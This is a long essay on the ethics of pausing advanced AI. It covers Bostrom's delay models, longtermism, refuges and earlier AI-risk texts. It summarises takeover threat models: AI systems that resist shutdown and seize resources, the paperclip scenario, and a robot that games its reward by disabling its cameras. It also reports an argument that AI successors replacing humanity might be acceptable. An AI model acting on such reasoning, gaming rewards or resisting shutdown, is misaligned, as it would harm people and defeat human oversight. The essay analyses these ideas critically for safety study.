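|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
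| Discounting, and life becomes twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discounting, better life and risk aversion | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favors waiting because it reduces the present value of the long life that a successful launch could bring. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, while ordinary life is worth 18. The threshold in the now-or-never choice therefore falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also better, the gain from launching grows again, and people lose more by waiting.

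Risk aversion means that people value each extra year less the longer they already expect to live. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom used a typical estimate from health economics, which makes a life twice as long only about 1.7 times as valuable. This lengthens the waits slightly, but the risk at launch is still high. In the last row of the table, people who start with a risk of 20% to 80% should launch once the risk has fallen to between 18% and 21%.

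The speed of safety progress matters as much as the starting risk. In the first version of the model, with a 50% risk, it is best to launch immediately if safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, because waiting achieves so little. At 10% a year the best wait is 9.4 years, and at 90% it is 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense when the risk is very high and falls slowly. If the risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. Someone as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, could therefore support a very long delay for the sake of living people alone.

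Bostrom assumes too high a death rate, which makes his waits too short. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a death rate of 0.78% makes the best wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even at 1% the best wait is between eight and nine years. With the death rate corrected, his calculation supports a much longer wait, though still far shorter than the delays that cosmic stakes could justify.

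### A pause at the end

When a pause happens may matter more than how long it lasts. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent but have not yet deployed it widely. They can then study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with the research. Progress slows after that because the easiest improvements come first.

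In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause before deployment is about four months if the risk today is 5%, nine months if it is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%.

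The break-even rule explains why the pauses are short. The first 1.3 years remove nearly half of the risk, so if it was 20% when the system became available, it falls to about 10.5%. Another year at the slower rate removes only half a percentage point, which is too little to offset a year's deaths, even at the actual death rate.

Bostrom also considered what happens if developers can reach this stage sooner. If today's risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan in the same scenario is to skip the five-year wait, build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He summed up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It gives people who count only the living a reason to speed up AI now and a reason to pause later.

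The case for speeding up is weaker than the case for the pause. It relies on invented rates of progress and assumes that researchers could progress just as rapidly at the end without the preceding five years of work. If they need those years to develop their methods and train more people, skipping them would slow the work done during the pause. A developer that rushes ahead may also have competitors too close behind for it to stop.

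Tests can help developers decide when to end a pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Developers run a test each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%.

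Testing can also shorten a pause. In one scenario it cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off, because developers launch safer systems sooner and hold back the more dangerous ones. Testing raises expected welfare in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. The gains are small partly because he assumed infrequent tests that miss a lot. The gains also depend on developers acting on the results.

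### Growth without longer lives

Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a year before his paper on safety spending. In his model, AI raises economic growth but brings the same risk of extinction every year it runs, so society must decide when to switch it off. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes once, at launch. According to Bostrom, Jones found that the best time to switch AI off depends heavily on how quickly extra income matters less to people as they get richer, and that people should accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

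A simplified example with a single gamble shows why. Jones's later paper valued a life at 180 years of consumption, which is 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life if 40 years remain. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times richer. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, people should accept up to a 34% chance of death for it. If extra income loses its value faster (a risk-aversion parameter of 2), they should accept only up to 17%. Unlimited wealth would raise that figure only to 18%.

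If AI also doubles the 40 years that people have left, the more cautious group should accept a risk of up to 58%. People who already live comfortably have limited reason to gamble their lives for more wealth, but a longer life gives them more time to enjoy everything else. A person who expects AI to bring prosperity but no great medical advance therefore has much less reason to hurry.

### The promise of a longer life

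The weakest part of Bostrom's argument is the assumption that superintelligence will bring such long lives. He considers 1,400 years cautious because it ignores possibilities such as copying minds into computers. But nobody has shown that medicine can stop aging, and intelligence alone may not be enough. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths instead of 62 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by less than 0.1 percentage points would then make up for the delay.

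Slow clinical trials would not reduce the harm from delay in the same way. If treatments arrive ten years after superintelligence, postponing the launch by a year still postpones the treatments by a year. People who die in the last year before the treatments arrive lose their chance of a longer life.

Critics also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Ordinary medical research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, might slow aging first. Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer wait. In one scenario with a 50% risk when the system becomes available, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality has already dropped to the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If people also discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is nearly 15 years. But he did not estimate how likely such medical progress is. Someone who thinks it has a good chance of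 happening in the next 20 years should favor a longer pause than his main results suggest.

### Who gains and who decides

Average life expectancy can hide large differences in who benefits. If only a tenth of people get the treatment that lets them live for 1,400 years, and everyone else still has 40, the average rises to 176 years. A risk of up to 77% is then acceptable under the now-or-never calculation, even though nine-tenths of people would face that risk and gain no extra years.

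Bostrom argued that giving priority to the worst off should shorten the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This holds only if they would receive the benefits. He rejected the view that life beyond about 70 adds little value, which would favor a much longer delay. One reason he gave is that people may value old age less when it brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

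Another criticism concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the now-or-never test, since the average would be 42 years per person (3% of 1,400). Bostrom replied that the test was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only when life expectancy rises, and leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. His later calculations include the declining value, but they average over everyone, so they don't settle whether it is permissible to kill some people so that others live longer.

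The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient may refuse an operation even when it would raise their life expectancy. With superintelligence, a company or government would make the choice for 8 billion people, many of whom do not want to live for centuries. A dying person could object that a pause also imposes a choice on them. But exposing everyone to a dangerous product is morally different from stopping a company from launching it, and most legal systems treat the two differently.

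People also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom thought that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, and living people can have it without believing that additional lives make the world better.

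Even a modest wish for humanity to survive lengthens the best wait considerably. In the first version of the model, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, the best wait would be about 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. Bostrom granted that people have wishes his calculation leaves out. He said he doesn't endorse its standpoint all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

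### Dangers that waiting may not reduce

Delay helps only with dangers that shrink over time. Safety research might make AI less likely to kill everyone but do nothing to stop a dictator from using obedient AI to rule forever. Suppose the total risk is 20% and safety work can reduce only half of it. If that work removes 10% of that half each year, the first year of delay lowers the total from 20% to 19%. That is enough for living people to gain at the actual death rate, but only about half of what is needed at Bostrom's.

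Possible permanent oppression also weakens the case for launching superintelligence at all. In Bostrom's model, death is the worst outcome, but some critics fear that the owners of superintelligence could keep everyone else in lasting servitude. A 30% chance of 1,400 miserable years could cancel out a 30% chance of 1,400 good ones. For someone who takes this risk seriously, the most useful delay would give governments time to limit the power of whoever controls AI.

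A pause can also make matters worse. Bostrom writes that development might move to less careful countries or secret military programs, or that computer hardware might keep improving until AI advances very suddenly when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early may also leave people less willing to support a later one that would do more good.

### Which delays the living should accept

Someone who counts only living people can easily support safety research and testing that cause little or no delay, because this work lowers the chance of death without making anyone wait much longer for a cure. A pause of months or a few years is also easy to defend if developers already have a dangerous system and are still making it safer quickly.

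Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and give up some of its lead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if American and Chinese developers are too close for that, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their main computing centers are idle.

Long moratoria are much harder to justify. The table shows how high the risk of launching today must be before a delay could benefit people now alive, even if the delay removed all the danger. It uses the earlier survival shares and keeps Bostrom's 1,400 years.

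| Launch delayed until | Share of today's people still alive | Risk today must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 95% | 4% |
| 2050 | 80% | 18% |
| 2100 | 15% | 82% |

For living people to gain from a delay that removed only part of the danger, the starting risk would have to be higher than for a delay that removed all of it. If the risk today is 25%, they would gain from waiting until 2050 only if the risk fell to about 8% or less.

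Supporters of a long moratorium can still appeal to the interests of the living if they think catastrophe is very likely, or that AI won't greatly extend life. Otherwise they need another argument, such as people's right not to have others gamble with their lives, or the value of future generations. They also need a way to end the moratorium. Bostrom warns that the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and that their successors may then feel the same.

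## What changes when future generations are counted

A long moratorium on AI is one policy that the interests of living people rarely support. We can find others by separating a catastrophe's effects on living people from its effects on everyone who would have come later. Derek Parfit did this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the survivors of the smaller one could rebuild.

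With today's population of about 8 billion, a war that kills 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more. Someone who counts only the living should therefore think extinction is about 1% worse than the first war.

Parfit's view can hold without a galactic population. If future lives count as much as present ones, it holds once the survivors' descendants number about 8 billion, fewer than Greaves and MacAskill expect in a single century. If a future life counts for only a hundredth as much, humanity would have to last about 8,000 more years at the rate they expect.

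### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this comparison to 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and had the smaller one kill 80% of people instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They randomly assigned participants to five groups, each with a different description. They also repeated the study with 855 Americans.

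| What the group read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that this future would be very long and better in every way | 77% | 67% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |

The percentages leave out people who gave some other ranking. Including them lowers the first three British figures by between 4 and 11 points.

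The 77% is easy to misread because that group was told the future would have no war, crime or depression, which is far more than anyone knows. The 50% is more relevant to real decisions, though the reminder stressed that extinction would leave humanity no future, which may have influenced some participants' answers. In the sterility version nobody dies, so the main thing total sterility adds is the end of humanity. Even so, most people in both countries did not find it uniquely bad.

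People who work on or support reducing existential risk answered differently. Of 28 who saw only the three outcomes and ranked them as expected, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the field attracts people who already see extinction as Parfit did.

### Refuges and who would pay for them

The main example of a pure longtermist good is a refuge, a large, well-stocked shelter from which survivors could rebuild civilization. Suppose refuges for 10,000 people cost $16.5 billion over ten years, and there is a 1% chance during that time of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside. The refuges would save 100 people in expectation, at $165 million each, at least ten times what American agencies would pay to save a life.

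If the survivors would have a one-in-ten chance of rebuilding, the refuges also lower the risk of losing humanity's whole future by 0.1 percentage points. If 100 trillion people could still live on Earth, that reduction is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, at about 17 cents per life.

Refuges would probably do less against AI than against a pandemic. A virus does not search for survivors, but a hostile AI could.

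Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people. They draw on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it assessed a rule on access to buildings and considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

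They are optimistic that longtermists can persuade people to pay, partly because of the Schubert experiments and partly because environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major cause in about sixty years. Newer surveys give some reason for caution. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, they spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. The lesson did not make people give preventing extinction a higher priority, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk this century to 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no lesson.

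But people can rank extinction sixth and still be willing to pay $5 a year to prevent it. In a separate survey of 185 Americans, the median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk. People tend to overstate what they would spend when the money is hypothetical, but $5 a year is a small amount.

### Would longtermists gain much by asking for more?

Shulman and Thornley claim that cost-benefit analysis, together with whatever citizens are willing to pay to help future people, would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy. They expect the most effective measures to pass the cost-benefit test, which leaves less risk for other measures to remove. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and two measures each halve the remaining risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes 0.25.

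In that example, adopting one measure achieves two-thirds of what both would, which is too little to count as almost as much. If cost-benefit analysis justified four such measures and a longtermist government added two more, the first four would achieve 95% of what all six would. So the claim is plausible if ordinary policy removes most of the risk.

Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cut the decade's 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. A further measure that halved the remaining risk would remove another 0.7 to 0.9 points, more than the whole package. Their argument therefore fails if such a measure exists but costs too much to be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

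A long delay of advanced AI could greatly reduce the risk and still fail the cost-benefit test, because many living people would die waiting for better medicine. Shulman and Thornley make the good practical argument that voters would not tolerate extreme sacrifices for the far future, so longtermists do better to ask for policies that voters will accept. They even want longtermists to commit to this compromise in private as well as in public, because people who feared that longtermists would impose such sacrifices might shut them out of politics. But a policy that cannot pass could still add a lot of safety.

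The two approaches would also divide the same budget differently. On Ord's estimates, a full-scale nuclear war this century is 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. Preventing nuclear war therefore does a great deal for people alive today but less for humanity's long-term survival. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strong longtermist government would move some of the money from reducing nuclear risk to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

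### Making a good future better

So far, the far future has mattered because humanity might not reach it. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, asks how good it will be if humanity does. He calls avoiding catastrophe "Surviving" and improving the future that follows "Flourishing", and compares how much there is to gain from each:

*gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival = S × (1 − F) ÷ [(1 − S) × F]*

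Here *S* is the chance that humanity survives this century, and *F* is the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach. MacAskill illustrates this with an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%, which are close to his own views. Raising *F* to 100% would then add 72% of the best future's value, 36 times the 2% added by raising *S* to 100%. Raising *F* from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as guaranteeing survival.

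These figures measure only how much there is to gain, and MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that this gain is hard to achieve. He concludes that work on survival and work on flourishing have roughly similar priority. He and Fin Moorhouse model the value of the future as the product of many factors between zero and one. With a hundred factors at 63% each, the product is about 10^-20. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that work on flourishing could then be astronomically more important than work on survival, even if progress on it were almost impossible. It also criticizes the model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing. If such futures are likely enough, helping humanity survive could do harm.

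MacAskill describes a common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we now want. Most people would be delighted to live there, but he thinks it might still be far worse than the best futures. People alive today have little to gain from closing that gap, so only someone with a strong concern for the far future has much reason to work on it.

Some of the practical proposals also help people alive today. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill recommends measures to stop anyone from using AI to seize power or entrench a dictatorship. People who expect to be alive in 2040 have an interest in preventing that.

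Space governance matters partly to people alive today, because a country or company that claimed the solar system's resources first might come to dominate everyone else. The sun alone produces a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. But almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and who gets them matters mainly to people in the far future. MacAskill suggests that new treaties could require international agreement before anyone claims those resources. He also wants to delay large-scale space settlement until people can make better decisions about it. Even by the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a short delay would lose only a tiny share of a very long future.

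MacAskill also wants researchers to work out what rights, if any, digital minds should have, which might include protection from suffering and payment for their work. Someone who counts only people alive today can ignore the welfare of such minds, but a near-termist who counts every being that can suffer has to consider it, because AI systems might be able to suffer within a few years. The stakes are much higher for a longtermist because digital minds might eventually make up most of the population.

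Nobody yet knows the right rules for space or AI rights, so MacAskill proposes laws that expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless legislators renew them. He warns that many of his ideas may prove misguided or even harmful.

### Grandchildren, unfinished work and ancestors

Most people care about future generations, but few care as much about someone born in a million years as about their own grandchildren. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* defends caring less about wellbeing the later it occurs. One reason they discuss is the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's idea of discounting for kinship. The next generation are collectively the children of the people now alive, while later generations are increasingly distant relatives.

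The table shows how much worse extinction is when future generations are counted, assuming 3 billion people would otherwise be born in each generation, or about 10 billion a century.

| How concern fades | Future lives after weighting | Loss compared with the deaths of the living alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the living count | 0 | The same |
| By half each generation | 3 billion | 1.4 times |
| By 10% each generation | 27 billion | 4.4 times |
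| By 1% each generation | 300 billion | 38 times |
| Not at all, for a million years | 100 trillion | 12,500 times |

Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a preference for the present probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. This is true of public spending that already passes a cost-benefit test counting only people alive today. If the choice between AI safety and bednets is close, a moderate concern for descendants could also favor AI safety, though a child saved from malaria may have descendants too.

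The value of refuges depends heavily on how quickly concern for future generations fades. If 10,000 survivors increased by 2% a year, they would need about 600 years to reach 3 billion births a generation. If concern falls by 10% each generation, the refuges in the earlier example would save a weighted life for around $5,000, roughly the cost of saving one with bednets. If it halves each generation, those distant descendants count for almost nothing and the refuges are very poor value for money.

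People can also care about humanity's survival without adding up future lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He argued that much of what they do, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless. If so, living people need successors to give meaning to their work.

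Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also appeals to the past. Some 10,000 generations have passed humanity down to us, and he thinks we may owe it to them not to let it end with us. This gives a reason to prevent extinction, but it does not determine how much a government should spend on doing so. Ord's suggestion of 1% of world output as a possible long-term target is a separate judgment about priorities.

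Ordinary people seem to share these concerns. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans why extinction would be bad. Respondents most strongly endorsed three reasons, none of which depends on humans leaving Earth: the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

### If AI takes humanity's place

An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, but an AI that did so might go on to settle the galaxy. Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum therefore argue that an AI takeover need not be a cosmic loss. If the AI's successors lived valuable lives in vast numbers, a utilitarian who gives equal weight to every mind would have no reason to prefer human descendants. The contributors compare this to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next.

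The comparison is unconvincing from the point of view of the living, since children do not normally kill the generations before them. But it creates a problem for anyone who relies on cosmic stakes alone. Suppose that humanity's future would contain 100 trillion lives. If AI successors would create only 90% as much value, the loss from a takeover is equivalent to 10 trillion lives. If they would create 0.01% more value than humans, the gain is equivalent to 10 billion lives, which outweighs the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive.

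The usual reply is that misaligned AI successors might create very little of value. They might not be conscious, or they might fill the galaxy with machinery that benefits no one. Human descendants inherit our genes and culture, so they are more likely to share our values. MacAskill groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction as a future of roughly zero value, and Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* describes the danger as permanent disempowerment by "valueless AIs".

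The contributors answer that AI systems learn from human writing, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems with goals and preferences. If consciousness depends on what a mind computes rather than what it is made of, such systems may well be conscious. They say nobody knows whether AI successors would do better or worse than humans, so we should not assume they would do worse.

Uncertainty about how much value AI successors would create does not remove the expected cosmic loss, however. If they are equally likely to create as much value as humans or none, the expected loss is still 50 trillion lives. The loss disappears only if successors have a good enough chance of doing better than humans. That isn't far-fetched on MacAskill's illustrative figures, because he expects a human future to be worth only 10% of the best future. AI successors with an even chance of reaching 20%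 and an even chance of creating nothing would match that expected value.

Anyone who finds this plausible can no longer use the cosmic argument to justify a long delay and has to rely on the interests of the living, which usually favor a much shorter delay. People who agree with Ord about the chain of generations can still object to the takeover, however happy the successors might be.

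## What the founding texts said was at stake

People can object to an AI that kills everyone without deciding whether its successors would lead valuable lives. Most of the texts that made AI risk a subject of study rely on ordinary objections like this, though some add cosmic ones. To separate the two, we can delete every passage that appeals to space settlement, digital minds or vast future populations, and ask whether the rest still gives a reason to work on AI risk. A text that passes this removal test may still be wrong about the danger, and its author may still have hoped for space settlement.

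Deleting by keyword would remove too much. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal Think, the "digital minds" are part of the danger. They are AI programs that multiply across cheap hardware until they outnumber people, and they might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. The simulated minds in *Astronomical Waste* are the people whose lives would be lost, and only passages of that kind should be deleted.

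### Turing, Wiener and Good

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing said that a machine that could think might be cleverer than us. Even if we kept control of it by cutting the power when necessary, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, which he said nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines was closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

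Turing did not discuss cosmic-scale futures in his talk. But if the danger was several centuries away, the people who would face it had not been born, so a text can be about future generations without mentioning space. Turing also proposed no precautions. He hoped that trying to build a thinking machine would help us find out how we think.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener recommended caution in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that machines that learned checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Their makers no longer fully controlled them, he wrote, and a machine that works faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and would drown if he had to search the library for the spell to stop it.

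Wiener's two main examples differ greatly in scale. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a general trains a machine to win war games, and the rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice "every interest we have at heart, even that of national survival" (p. 1357). The same mistake causes both disasters. Before starting a machine we can't stop in time, Wiener wrote, we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" (p. 1358). His argument holds even if we consider only the people alive when the machine is running.

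The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to a "Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race" (p. 17). In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected more familiar troubles. Machines might cure so many diseases that the world became overpopulated, and efficient robots would put people out of work. Rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations (pp. 194–195). He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, when most of his readers would still be alive.

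*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary maker James Barrat points out that people who quote the passage about the last invention usually leave out both the proviso and the paper's opening sentence. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, thinks Good was looking for a way out of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war.

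Good's argument easily passes the removal test, because its stated stake is human survival. But Good was arguing for building the machine quickly, provided it was safe. By 1998, 33 years later, he still saw human survival as the stake but feared that building the machine would endanger it. In a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

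### Yudkowsky's button

Eliezer Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006 and published it in 2008 as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. He began by arguing that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but many might press one they confidently believed would do something else. He therefore worried about a scenario in which "the Earth is destroyed by mistake".

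The mistake has three parts. People assume that any intelligence will resemble a person, because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was human. Yudkowsky answered that two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia. People also underestimate what intelligence can do. They think of an absent-minded professor, when they should think of the gap between humans and mice, or of how a species without strong claws or teeth came to build tanks. Finally, researchers may assemble a powerful AI from methods that happen to work, without understanding how the whole system behaves, and expect it to be friendly because they want it to be.

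Anyone alive when the researchers press the button has a reason to care about this danger. Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky writes, in the best-known statement of the danger, that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The argument holds even if we count only the people alive at the time.

Comparing AI safety with other causes requires a probability of catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's chapter gives little basis for estimating one. He conceded that AI has no equivalent of the actuarial statistics that exist for asteroids, but thought this made it "more worrisome, not less" because thin evidence leaves more room for bias. Bias can also lead people to overestimate a danger, so the lack of statistics can't by itself show that the danger is large.

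### *Superintelligence* without the cosmos

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the hardest case, because its author had already calculated how many lives the galaxies could hold. The argument that AI could escape control has three premises:

1. The first superintelligent system may gain such a lead that nobody can stop it.
2. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
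3. Almost any open-ended goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to avoid being switched off (instrumental convergence).

Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* argues that people are made of useful atoms and depend on resources that a superintelligent system could use for something else, so the outcome could easily be one in which "humanity quickly becomes extinct".

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* refers to space in two ways. A box in chapter 6 estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives. This estimate describes how much humanity stands to lose, and the argument doesn't need it. Bostrom also uses space to describe what an AI might do. Given the goal of making paperclips, it might convert "first the Earth and then increasingly large chunks of the observable universe" into paperclips. An AI confined to Earth would have less to gain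 from expansion, but converting the Earth would still kill everyone.

The book's case that AI is dangerous therefore holds without cosmic-scale futures, but its ranking of priorities depends on them. In the last chapter, Bostrom calls reducing existential risk and making "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". He was right to qualify this, because a reader who accepts his account of the danger but rejects the impersonal view has good reason to fund research on controlling AI, but much less reason to accept a long delay in building it.

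### Office robots and gorillas

Two years later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. They mentioned the risk from superintelligent agents, but thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that relying on such scenarios can make the discussion needlessly speculative (section 1).

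The main example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own cameras. It has to learn to throw away candy wrappers but keep lost cellphones, although nobody can check every decision. It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. What it learned in an office may also be dangerous in a factory.

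This case for research doesn't depend on cosmic-scale futures. Amodei and colleagues expected the work to matter more as systems gained direct control over things like industrial processes, where people may be unable to correct the harm. But a robot breaking a vase or burning out a socket is weak evidence that AI could kill billions. That conclusion requires an argument that the same faults will persist in far more powerful systems, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Bostrom tried to provide. A reader who considers only the robot examples has a reason to fund safety engineering, but not yet to put it ahead of fighting malaria.

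In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, criticizes how the field defines success. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and reward it for achieving it, so if they have left something out, a more capable machine does more damage. In one of his examples (chapter 5), governments ask a future AI to reverse ocean acidification quickly. It finds a catalyst that does so, but the reaction uses up so much of the atmosphere's oxygen that people suffocate.

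Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose future now depends on what people decide to do. He fears that humans will lose their "supremacy and autonomy", which could happen even if everyone survived. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore ask permission and let people switch them off.

Russell's case for that remedy relies on the next half-century, not the far future. In chapter 6, he answers people who say it is too early to worry by imagining an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years after the book appeared. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. Many of the victims would have been born after 2019, but they would be the children and grandchildren of his readers, and many of the younger readers would still be alive.

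### Ord's several reasons

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is openly longtermist, and its eighth chapter describes a humanity that might spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years. Yet the second chapter gives several separate grounds for preventing existential catastrophe:

- **The present.** A catastrophe could kill everyone alive, or leave the survivors in misery.
- **The future.** It would destroy everything that later generations might have been and done.
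- **The past.** It would break the chain of generations to whom we owe what we have.
- **Character.** A civilization that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience, as a reckless person does.
- **Cosmic significance.** If there is no other intelligent life, the universe would lose the only beings able to understand it.

The first, third and fourth remain without the cosmic passages, as does the part of the second about later generations on Earth. The book therefore passes the removal test more easily than one might expect from its subject.

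But Ord does not give these grounds equal weight in the rest of the book. He ranks dangers by their threat to "humanity's longterm potential", which puts AI far above nuclear war. If the present were his main concern, he would give far more attention to a war that killed half the world's people.

The texts therefore all warn of losing control of AI, but they differ on what follows from that. In the table, the far future is "essential" if a text's case for acting depends on it and "additional" if it does not.

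| Text | What would be lost | Role of the far future | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Humanity's place as the most intelligent species | No cosmic future, but the danger may be centuries away | None about safety |
| Wiener, 1960 | Anything from a business to a nation | Absent | Check the purpose before starting the machine |
| Good, 1965 | Human survival | Absent | Build the machine early, and keep it under control |
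| Yudkowsky, 2008 | The Earth and everyone on it | Additional at most | Learn how to make AI friendly before building it |
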